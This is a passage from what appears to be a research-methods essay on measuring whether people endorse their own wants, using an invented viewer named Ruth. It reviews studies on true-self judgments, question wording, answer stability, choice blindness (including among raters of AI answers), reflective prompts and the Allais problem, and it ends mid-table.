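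People don't reliably report such influences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. Asking Ruth whether the word "should" had affected her answer would therefore tell us little. Wu also cites a study in which simple changes in wording or display shifted people's preferences between AI outputs.

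### Which want is "really you"

Asking Ruth which of her wants is really her probably makes a respectable answer more likely, even though an interviewer might ask it to get past such answers. People tend to count whatever they find morally good as part of a person's true self.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, asked participants to imagine someone quite unlike them whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that the person's true self had come out when the change was morally good than when it was bad. Their answers also varied with their own values, as liberals and conservatives were each more likely than the other group to see the true self in changes towards their own political views.

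Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same two patterns. The table shows how much of the variation in answers each pattern explained, after setting other factors aside.

| Pattern | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes reflect the true self more than bad ones | 39% | 20% |
| People see the true self in changes towards their own politics | 4% | 35% |

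The second effect is so much larger in the replication that its real size is unclear. The difference may have arisen because the new survey let people call themselves independent, while the original made everyone choose between liberal and conservative. The tendency to see the true self as good does not seem limited to Americans or to people who think well of others, since *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it across cultures and among misanthropes.

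Participants in these experiments judged strangers, but Lee and Feldman cite other studies in which people also saw their own true selves as morally good. If Ruth thinks watching videos all evening is a bit shameful, she will probably say the wish to stop is the real her. That answer mostly repeats her moral opinion of the habit, which the interviewer could have asked for directly.

The interviewer has the same bias. An interviewer who thinks phones are harmful may take Ruth's wish as what she really wants and her enjoyment as a bad habit, while one who thinks people feel too guilty about leisure may conclude the opposite. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) lists other judgments that depend on the observer's morals, including what a person values and whether they have been weak-willed. If researchers classify interviews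 by what people "really" want, at least two researchers with different opinions about phones should classify them separately.

People also disagree about what a real self is. The blog Practical Ethics discusses Knobe's example of Pierpont, a man who has homosexual urges and disapproves of them because of what his church taught him. According to Knobe, members of the public tend to think the urges reflect Pierpont's real self, while most philosophers think the values he endorses do. Ruth therefore has to choose a theory of the real self to answer a question about hers. It is much clearer to ask her, "Which of these wants do you approve of having?"

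### Testing the wording with random versions

The surveys that seemed to give conflicting results about young people's regret over social media differed in both their questions and their respondents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the wording. A researcher can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question.

Suppose 800 people who watch short videos take part, and all the numbers are invented. A random 400 see the statement "I am content with how much I want these videos", and 62% agree. The other 400 choose whether they would like to want the videos more, less or about as much as they do, and 48% choose "about as much". If both answers count as endorsing the want, the difference is 14 percentage points. Its standard error is

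√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7 to 21 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the wording is the only other thing that differed between the groups. With 100 people per version, the same 14 points would have an interval from just above 0 to about 28, which is too wide to be of much use.

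Most people endorse their viewing under the first wording but not under the second. The test doesn't show which figure is right, though the second question is probably better because it makes each answer equally easy to give. A careful report would give both figures and not claim a majority.

The same method can isolate a particular suspected fault. These pairs are also invented.

| Suspected fault | Half the people see | The other half see |
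|---|---|---|
| Respectable answers | Should you want these videos less? | Would you like to want these videos less? |
| Assent | Agree or disagree: I am content with how much I want these videos | Agree or disagree: I would like to want these videos less |
| Order | Questions about sleep, then the question about wanting | The question about wanting, then questions about sleep |

To check for assent, the researcher should add the two percentages. If 62% agree that they are content and 50% agree that they would like to want the videos less, the total is 112%. At least 12% of people, give or take about 7 points, would apparently have agreed with both statements, even though they contradict each other.

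A gap between "should" and "would you like" is harder to interpret, because the two questions ask different things. People may also give the answer that sounds respectable to both. Hiding individual answers is one way around this. Half the people see four harmless statements about their evenings, such as "I usually cook", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I would like to want short videos less". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people hold the wish, though nobody can tell which ones. If 60% claim it when an interviewer asks them outright, some of them are probably giving the respectable answer. But the estimate from the counts is imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval around that 40% runs from about 26% to 54%, even with 400 people per version.

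### Asking the same people again

Even a well-worded question can produce answers that change from week to week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this by asking people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the details to make people less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer from memory.

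When almost everybody agreed on a pair, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less. For controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report a rate of around 10% to 18%. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, the rate was between 12% and 14% for each of the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

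These figures make people look steadier than they would in an ordinary retest, because the researchers compared each answer with the person's most common one. Even someone who answers at random scores at least 50% on this measure. A person who chooses patient A in 86% of sessions would give different answers on two randomly chosen days about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73% for models of two different people. The difference was small partly because the models were imperfect. When the researchers simulated participants who applied a fixed rule every time, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of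 the time.

The samples were small, and over a third of the people who signed up answered too few questions to stay in the analysis. Participants also had no stake in who got the kidney. Ruth knows more about her evenings than they knew about the patients, so her answers may be steadier. Still, the result suggests that researchers should expect little change when a person's answer is obvious and a good deal when the decision is close.

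A simple retest of an endorsement question requires asking it only twice. In a hypothetical example, 100 people say whether they endorse their viewing, then answer the same question a month later.

| | Endorse later | Do not endorse later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse at first | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Do not endorse at first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, 22 changed their answer, so the test-retest agreement is (60 + 18) / 100, or 78%. The two totals don't show these changes, because the share who endorse only moves from 70% to 72%.

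That sounds high, but people would often agree with themselves by luck when most answers are yes. If the second answers had nothing to do with the first, both would be yes 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4% of the time and both no 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of the time, which makes 58.8% in total. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond luck, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.78 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) ≈ 0.47

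A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.47, the answers are informative about the group but a weak basis for decisions about one person. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If half the people had endorsed on each occasion, the same 78% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56, so researchers should publish the whole table.

The table also shows that people who endorsed their viewing at first were less likely to change their answer than people who did not. A month later, 14% of the 70 people who had endorsed it no longer did, while 40% of the 30 who had not endorsed it now did. A company that treated the first answers as final would therefore be wrong about a much larger share of the second group.

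### Error, indecision or learning

A changed answer can still be a good one. Ruth may have tapped the wrong button the first time, or she may be torn and answer differently each time. She may also have kept a sleep diary in the meantime and learned something, in which case the change shouldn't count against her.

In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues checked for slips by following each choice with a window that showed which patient would get the kidney and let people go back. People went back less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair, far less often than they changed their answers on the controversial pairs, so noticed slips can't explain much of the change. This check would miss slips by people who tap "continue" without reading.

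Indecision fits the evidence better, because on controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, for example, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1). They also changed their answers more often when the weights implied by their other answers rated the two patients nearly equal. But someone who wavers between two patients may be torn or may not mind which one gets the kidney. The researcher can offer "I can't decide" and "either is fine" as separate answers, and ask how close the decision felt.

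Asking a third time helps identify learning. Suppose nobody has learned anything, and each person has a fixed chance of saying yes on any day. Among those whose first two answers differ, yes-then-no is as likely as no-then-yes, so half should return to their first answer on the third occasion, whatever their individual chances. Of the 22 people who changed, about 11 should go back, though anywhere from 7 to 15 would be unremarkable. If 18 keep their new answer, something has probably changed their minds. If 18 return to their first answer, the second occasion was probably unusual, perhaps because it fell during a holiday.

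A lasting change could still come from a mood or an alarming newspaper story. To test whether a particular fact caused it, the researcher can tell that fact to a random half of the people between the first and second occasions. If many more people in that half change their answers and keep the new ones, the fact had an effect. Asking people why they changed is also useful, but people can fluently explain answers they never gave.

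### Answers that people never gave

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that an answer presented as their own has been altered, and they often defend it. In the first such experiment, people chose the face they found more attractive from two photographs, and were sometimes handed the rejected photograph through a card trick. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the switches went unnoticed at the time. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had.

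Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a similar effect with moral opinions instead of faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". Some people rated general principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper glued lightly to the first page of a questionnaire on a clipboard. When people folded that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

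| Statements | Noticed at the time | Noticed then, or claimed so afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 50.0% |

The second column is a generous count, because it includes anyone who said, after the researchers showed them the trick, that they had felt something was wrong. Even so, 69% of people accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed, and judged that 53% of people had argued clearly for the opposite of what they first said.

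Trust in the form is a more likely explanation for some of the failures than a lack of real opinions. People expect a form to show what they wrote on it, and those who did notice a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. A person who accepts a reversed answer may therefore have had an opinion but trusted the form over their memory. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions, since that would mean half the Swedish population had no opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day.

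People can then come to hold the view in the false answer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. People corrected 48.4% of the altered answers. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original rating.

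| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The 41% overstates the effect of the trick, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less sure of their answer, and unsure answers tend to change anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since answers were altered at random. After a week, about 26% of altered answers (0.516 × 41% + 0.484 × 10%) had switched sides, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. A brief false report therefore reversed roughly one opinion in seven for at least a week. By contrast, Strandberg and colleagues note that an earlier study using faces found a change in preference at first but none a week later.

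Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. When participants accepted an altered answer, the first group's opinions moved about 20 points on the 100-point scale within minutes, and the second group's moved about 29. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment with 232 people fully replicated these findings. Asking people for reasons can therefore move them further from what they thought before.

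These results also limit what a retest can establish. The unaltered answers were quite stable over the week, with 88% staying on the same side, but an opinion that is stable without interference can still change in response to a false report.

### People who rate AI answers

Wu applied the method to the kind of ratings that companies use to train AI assistants. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. For four of each person's pairs, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

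But the explanations do not show that people took over the wrong choice 91% of the time.

| What the explanation said | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The displayed answer was not the one selected | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only the third row clearly shows people defending a choice they had not made. Those in the second row may have partly remembered what they chose, and many of those in the last row were perhaps just trying to finish the page. Language models did the sorting, though Wu checked the results by hand. The page never showed the two answers side by side, so people had to remember unfamiliar text they had read once. Their choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so many of them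 probably had little preference to begin with.

The experiment still gives reason not to treat a rater's explanation as proof that the rating was sincere. According to Wu, the explanations of unnoticed swaps were no shorter than genuine ones, and people did not write them any faster.

### Do firm views resist?

Some of the evidence supports the view that people miss alterations only where they hardly care, and that nobody could persuade Ruth she was happy with a habit she has disliked for a year. In the questionnaire experiment, the more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice that their answer had been reversed. On the tablet, people's confidence had averaged 70 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 56 for those they accepted. They were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confident.

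This protection is far from complete. In the questionnaire experiment, participants missed 31.4% of the reversals even among ratings at the ends of the scale. Part of the apparent protection may come from the size of the change, since reversing a 9 to a 1 moves it eight points, while reversing a 6 to a 4 moves it only two. Hall and colleagues suggest that a fair test would move every answer by the same distance.

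People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at spotting reversals, and political involvement made no difference in the second tablet experiment. So the reply is right about confidence in a particular answer, but not about people who merely think of themselves as firm. A researcher should ask Ruth how sure she is about wanting the videos less, rather than infer it from how principled she sounds. She has given the same answer for a year, which is a reason to expect her to notice if it were altered, but nobody has run the experiment on wishes like hers.

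Researchers could alter some of people's recorded endorsement answers to see which ones they hold firmly. They would have to tell participants soon afterwards, because the alteration can have a lasting effect on their views. They should also show some unaltered answers, because if someone "corrects" those too, the corrections aren't evidence of firm views. Most projects don't need this deception and can show participants their recorded answer next to the alternatives and ask whether it is the one they meant. This check matters more when software has reworded the answer, for example as a values card, which is a short statement of what a person attends to when choosing. An inaccurate card can mislead people in the same way as an altered answer. Interviewers should ask for reasons only after the participant has confirmed the answer, because people can talk themselves into an answer that was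 recorded wrongly.

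## Prompting people to reflect before they answer

Ruth can say in about ten seconds whether she would like to want her evening videos less, but a researcher may reasonably want her to think for longer. A reflective prompt is an instruction or question that makes a person think before answering. Good prompts lead people to consider facts and trade-offs that a quick answer leaves out. But a prompt can also push people towards whatever is easiest to put into words, and they may later be less happy with their choice.

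### Five prompts and their scripts

The scripts below are invented.

| Prompt | Script for Ruth | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Tomorrow at six we will ask whether you would like to want your evening videos more, less or about as much. Please don't decide before then. | Let the pull of the moment fade and give her time to check facts |
| Writing down reasons | Write down your reasons for being content with how much you want these videos, and your reasons for wishing it were different. | Take her beyond the first thing that comes to mind |
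| Considering the opposite | You said you would like to want the videos less. Suppose that is a mistake. What is the best reason for thinking so? | Counter the habit of looking only for reasons that support one's first answer |
| Imagining a later self | Imagine looking back on these evenings a year from now. How would you feel about having wanted the videos this much? | Make her consider effects that come later |
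| Advising someone else | A friend has your job and your bedtime, and wants these videos as much as you do. Should she try to want them less? | Give her some distance from her own craving |

Some of these scripts push people towards a particular answer. Considering the opposite moves everyone away from what they first said, so a researcher who uses it only on people who are content will produce discontent. When the script asks about a later self, the date matters a lot, because people seem to regret restraint more as the years pass. Ruth may answer differently if asked about "tomorrow morning" than if asked about "in five years".

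Advising a friend creates distance, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) point out in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that it also makes people think about what is desirable in the abstract. Ruth's advice may differ from what she wants for herself, as with the feeds that people curated for a fictional reader.

### Time to think

Economists have tried waiting periods in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. In the early 1990s Dale Whittington and colleagues gave some households in Nigeria time to think before saying how much they would pay for a better water supply. Those households offered less than households that had to answer on the spot, and results were similar in later surveys about vaccines. The lower figures are probably more realistic, because people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. A delay gives a household time to work out what else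 the money has to cover. It also gives people time to ask their families, so the answer may no longer be one person's own.

Waiting also affects choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) reports several experiments, including one in the field in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that made some people wait between learning about a choice and making it. Those people made substantially less short-sighted decisions than people who didn't have to wait.

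The usual explanation of short-sighted choices can't account for this. In the standard model of present bias, people multiply the value of anything they can't have immediately by a number β less than 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and the choice is between $10 now and $13 in a week, with no further discount for the length of the delay.

| How the person chooses | Value of $10 | Value of $13 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
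| At once | 10 | 9.1 | $10 |
| Hears the offer today and chooses tomorrow, with the $10 available on the spot | 10 | 9.1 | $10 |
| Commits today to $10 tomorrow or $13 a week after that | 7 | 9.1 | $13 |

According to the model, committing in advance should reduce short-sightedness, while waiting should make no difference. Imas and colleagues found that waiting did reduce it, and by more than committing in advance did. They take this as a sign that people use the time to deliberate.

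Waiting before a choice might also make people more patient without making them deliberate. Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, suggest that people may come to value a reward more because they have waited for it. If so, the wait changes what people want without any weighing of reasons. A researcher could test this by giving half of the participants a demanding task during the wait. If they become just as patient as the others, thinking about the choice is probably not the cause.

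It is safer to assume that a waiting period helps only if people have something to think about and can look at the facts again. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people chose among four imaginary cars. Of those who solved anagrams before choosing, 60% picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the decision. This result fits the claim, once made, that people choose better when they don't think at all, but the second group had to remember 40 facts that had appeared one at a time in random order. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had thought about it or been distracted. If Ruth has a day to decide, the researcher should give her the viewing log to keep.

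### Writing before choosing privacy settings

Asking people to write before they answer takes less time than making them wait a day. In *To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded*, Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) tested a writing prompt on 104 American Facebook users. Each person chose 14 privacy and security settings, such as whether search engines could link to their profile. Before seven of the choices, they had to think about which option they would pick and write at least 50 characters on how it would affect their experience on Facebook.

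Some people then saw a note beside one option saying that cybersecurity experts, or a majority of people, recommended it. Others saw a note marking Facebook's default, and a control group saw no note. The experts and the majority had recommended the same settings, most of which were more private than Facebook's defaults. The percentages below are a typical participant's chances of choosing the recommended setting, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

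| Note beside an option | Without writing | After writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 52% |
| Recommended by experts or the majority | 80% | 63% |
| Facebook default | 61% | 69% |

In Krsek and colleagues' study, writing had almost the same effect on people who had seen no suggestion as on people who had, and the difference was far from significant. Writing seems to have moved people away from the recommended settings whether or not anybody had recommended them. The table therefore doesn't really support the paper's conclusion that writing weakens the influence of other people's suggestions.

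The last row is more encouraging, because people who wrote first moved towards the experts' settings without seeing the experts' advice. The researchers read this as a rejection of Facebook's suggestion, but writing made no significant difference to how often people chose the default itself. Some settings had more than two options, so people could move towards the recommended one without leaving the default any more often.

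The wording of the prompt may explain why writing lowered the other two figures. A question about "your experience on Facebook" probably makes people think of their friends before data theft. People who wrote about their social lives had about half the odds of choosing the recommended setting (odds ratio 0.53), while those who wrote about security had about four times the odds. People who already cared about security would naturally write about it, so the writing may not have caused the choice.

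The experiment shows that a short and apparently neutral writing task can change people's answers a good deal, but not which settings they endorse. Someone who wants old school friends to find her by her email address, for example, has a good reason to ignore the experts.

### Jams and college courses

The best-known evidence that thinking about reasons can do harm comes from a jam tasting. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. The experts had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who turned the study into a teaching exercise. After tasting the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their college major. The experimenter threw away what the students had written, and everyone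 rated the jams anonymously.

The ratings of students who had written about their major correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had written about the jams.

A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result. Students who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, here the evaluations of students who had taken the courses. The same was true of students who had to evaluate every feature of every course. Evaluating all the features made the courses seem more alike, so a long checklist isn't a safe replacement for asking people to give open-ended reasons.

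The MIT Press Reader suggests that memory may partly explain the jam result. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to recall the first jam after tasting four others. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle the matter.

A more basic objection is that students don't have to like what experts like. If Ruth prefers the jam that experts ranked 24th and enjoys it at breakfast, she hasn't made a mistake.

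### Choosing a poster and living with it

Timothy Wilson's next study addressed this objection by letting people judge their own choices a few weeks later. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 female students looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". A random half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans.

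All the students rated the posters and then, as a surprise, chose one to take home. They chose alone, from rolled-up copies, so the experimenter couldn't see what they took. About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of them by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. In the table, satisfaction combines these answers on a scale where the average is 0.

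| | Wrote about something else | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 95% | 64% |
| Rating of the chosen poster on the day, out of 9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Satisfaction weeks later | +0.26 | −0.26 |

On the day they chose their posters, the students who had written reasons liked them at least as much as the other students liked theirs, so their dissatisfaction developed later. An interviewer who asked them to confirm their choice that afternoon would have found no sign of it.

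Wilson and colleagues think that writing reasons led some students to choose a poster they didn't really like, but that can explain only part of the result. Among students who took home a Monet or a Van Gogh, those who had written reasons were still less satisfied (−0.10) than those who had not (0.23). Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the students sorted themselves into these groups and some groups were tiny.

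Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the poster study, and related findings are mixed. *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) cites later work on art in which reasoning led novices to depart from expert ratings or to feel regret. But in the first experiment of *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009), giving reasons before rating the options made no significant difference. Harm from giving reasons is therefore a real possibility, but it has not been established as a general rule.

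### Reasons that are easy to say

The proposed explanation is that people don't fully know why they like things, so when asked, they give reasons that are easy to put into words. They then adopt the opinion those reasons imply. Over the following weeks, the reasons fade and people go back to judging as they usually do.

Writing down reasons could reverse a choice. Suppose a student judges posters by their mood, which is hard to describe, and by how funny they are, which is easy to describe. Mood normally counts for 70% of her opinion, but only 30% after she writes down her reasons.

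| | Mood | Humour | Usual score | Score after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Cat photograph | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

She takes the cat poster home because it scores 6.2. When she goes back to her usual weights, it scores 3.8, and she could have had a poster that scores 5.9.

The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although students who wrote no reasons clearly preferred the paintings. The opinions implied by their reasons also correlated strongly with their ratings (0.93 on average). The experimenter had thrown their reasons away and the ratings were anonymous, which makes it less likely that the students just wanted to look consistent, a possibility that the MIT Press Reader raises about the jam study.

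If the explanation is right, writing down reasons does harm only when the features that are easy to describe favour a different option from the features that usually matter, and the person's usual weights are good. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people like for a few obvious reasons, so explaining those reasons is unlikely to mislead anyone. If someone's usual weights ignore something important, the prompt is meant to change them. For example, at ten at night Ruth may give no weight to having to get up at six.

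Reflection should therefore help most with questions about facts and trade-offs, and be riskiest with questions about taste and feeling. The most direct support comes from *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000), which found that giving reasons made people's judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one.

The effect of explaining may also depend on experience. Leisti and Häkkinen reproduce a scheme that separates knowledge people can put into words from knowledge they have only through practice. Explaining should disturb people who have plenty of practice but few words, and help people who know the relevant concepts but have little practice. It should make little difference to experts, who have both kinds of knowledge, or to complete novices, who have neither. The results of the poster study roughly fit these predictions.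 Writing reasons lowered satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 among students who had taken few art courses, and from 0.14 to −0.02 among the others, though the difference between the two groups was not significant.

Leisti and Häkkinen asked people to choose between photographs with slight defects such as blur. They measured inconsistency by counting how often someone preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. Explaining their choices didn't make people more consistent while the task was new, but it helped them become more consistent as they went on. A researcher who prompts Ruth once, on a question she has never considered, may therefore see little of this benefit.

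Ruth has had hundreds of evenings of videos and would struggle to explain why a man falling off a paddleboard cheers her up. She can easily explain that sleep is healthy and that novels are good for her. A request for reasons will probably produce a list that is too hard on the videos, even if it asks for both sides. It is better to split the task:

- For facts and trade-offs, ask her to write: "How much sleep do you get after an evening of videos? What would you do with the time if you wanted them less?"
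- For enjoyment, ask only for a rating: "How much do you enjoy the videos while you are watching?"

Wilson and colleagues note that concentrating on a feeling, without trying to explain it, doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

Endorsement is supposed to rest on reasons, and a person can endorse a want that makes her life harder, so Ruth's written reasons can count even if she is less satisfied afterwards. But they have to be reasons she actually cares about, and how easily she can express them is a poor test of that. More thinking may not help. Wilson and colleagues report that people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Benjamin Franklin's method might do better. In 1772 he advised a friend to write pros and cons in two columns over three or four days, adding each motive as it occurred to him. Such a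 list may include considerations that don't come to mind in the first ten minutes.

### When thinking about values changes them

Many reflective exercises start with values and ask, for example, whether Ruth's evenings fit how much she cares about self-discipline. Such a question can change how much she says she cares. Rahman and colleagues summarise a review of 25 experiments that tried to change how important people consider one value compared with others. The experiments shifted reported priorities by a small to medium amount. Some asked people to analyse their reasons for holding a named value, some made them dissatisfied with themselves by confronting them with their own values, and others reminded them of death.

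A small to medium effect can change a survey's conclusion. Suppose half of respondents endorse a want, and an exercise moves opinion by 0.3 standard deviations toward endorsing it. If opinions follow a bell curve, the share who endorse the want rises from 50% to about 62%.

Researchers designed these experiments to change people's priorities, so a neutral prompt would probably have less effect. But after one 30-minute exercise, researchers could still detect a change four weeks later. Even if someone gives the same answer a month later, the prompt may have caused it.

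Asking people to write about only one side is particularly risky because they persuade themselves. Krsek and colleagues describe a study in which customers who wrote about why their waitress deserved a tip became more generous than customers who read reasons for tipping. If a researcher asks Ruth only why she would be better off without her want, she may persuade herself that she would be. Prompts should ask for reasons on both sides and should not name a value unless Ruth has mentioned it herself. The same applies when a language model delivers the prompt.

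### Comparing prompted and unprompted groups

The researcher can't remove every such influence, but can measure a prompt's influence by giving the prompt to only some people. In an invented example, the researcher asks 900 people who watch short videos whether they would like to want the videos more, less or about as much as they do now. The researcher randomly assigns 300 people to each of three groups. The first group answers immediately. The other two write for three minutes before answering, one about their journey to work and the other about reasons for and against wanting the videos as much as they do. A month later, everyone answers again without a prompt.

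| Group | "About as much" on the day | "About as much" a month later |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60% | 59% |
| Wrote about their journey | 58% | 60% |
| Wrote reasons | 44% | 57% |

Writing about the journey takes the same time and effort as writing reasons, so the 14-point gap between those two groups (95% interval about 6 to 22 points) is the effect of thinking about reasons. The first two groups differ by only 2 points, which suggests that pausing and typing make little difference by themselves.

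By the following month the gap has almost gone. Reporting only the 44% would therefore suggest that most people have a settled objection to their want, when the same people mostly say otherwise if asked without a prompt. If the figure had stayed at 44%, the prompt would have had a lasting effect, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether people had learned something or talked themselves into objecting.

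Splitting the third group helps to check whether the prompt favors one answer. Half could start with their reasons for being content and the other half with their reasons for wishing to change. If 52% of the first half and 36% of the second say "about as much", the order of the task is strongly affecting the answers, and the average of 44% means very little.

The poster study suggests one more comparison, which doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what Ruth should want. After answering, everyone chooses a daily limit on videos for the next three weeks, or no limit. The researcher then calls every participant, asks whether they kept the limit and are glad they chose it, and compares the groups. If the people who wrote reasons set stricter limits but are less often glad of them, the prompt has probably misled them.

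## Showing people where their choices and principles conflict

A reflective prompt leaves Ruth to think of the relevant considerations herself. A researcher can instead show her two of her answers that conflict, a choice and a principle she accepts on reflection, and ask what she wants to do about the conflict. Her response is evidence about which of the two she endorses, provided the researcher hasn't hinted at the right answer.

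### The procedure

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether Ruth endorses watching videos on evenings when her sister is free to talk.

1. Record choices that Ruth can still change. On Monday she plans her week and puts down videos for Thursday evening.
2. Separately, record which principles she accepts. She agrees with "When my sister is free to talk, I would rather talk to her than watch videos."
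3. Show her both answers, check that they are what she meant, and point out that her sister is free on Thursday.
4. Let her change the plan, change the principle, change both or leave both alone.

People should be able to change a principle by adding an exception to it, because they often deal with contradictions that way. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people everyday generalisations, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and facts that contradicted them. Participants had to accept the new fact and explain the contradiction. In 83% of the explanations the researchers could classify, people changed the generalisation, for example by adding that some people cope well with worry. The study looked at beliefs rather than preferences, but Ruth might similarly add "unless I've had a miserable day" to her principle.

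She also needs the option to keep both answers. She may approve of the principle as a guide for most weeks and still want videos this Thursday. If the form makes her choose between them, she has to report a change of mind she hasn't had.

The wording matters for the same reason. "Your plan breaks your own principle. Would you like to correct it?" implies that Ruth's plan is wrong. It is better to say: "You said you would rather talk to your sister when she is free. You chose videos for Thursday, when she is free. You can change either answer, change both, or leave them as they are." The form should not preselect any of these options.

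### The Allais problem

The best-studied conflict of this kind is about gambling. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put it to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing a theory of rational choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe the version that Savage later published. A person makes two separate choices:

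- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble 4 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They prefer a guaranteed fortune to a risky one, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for five times the money.

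The conflict is easier to see if each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
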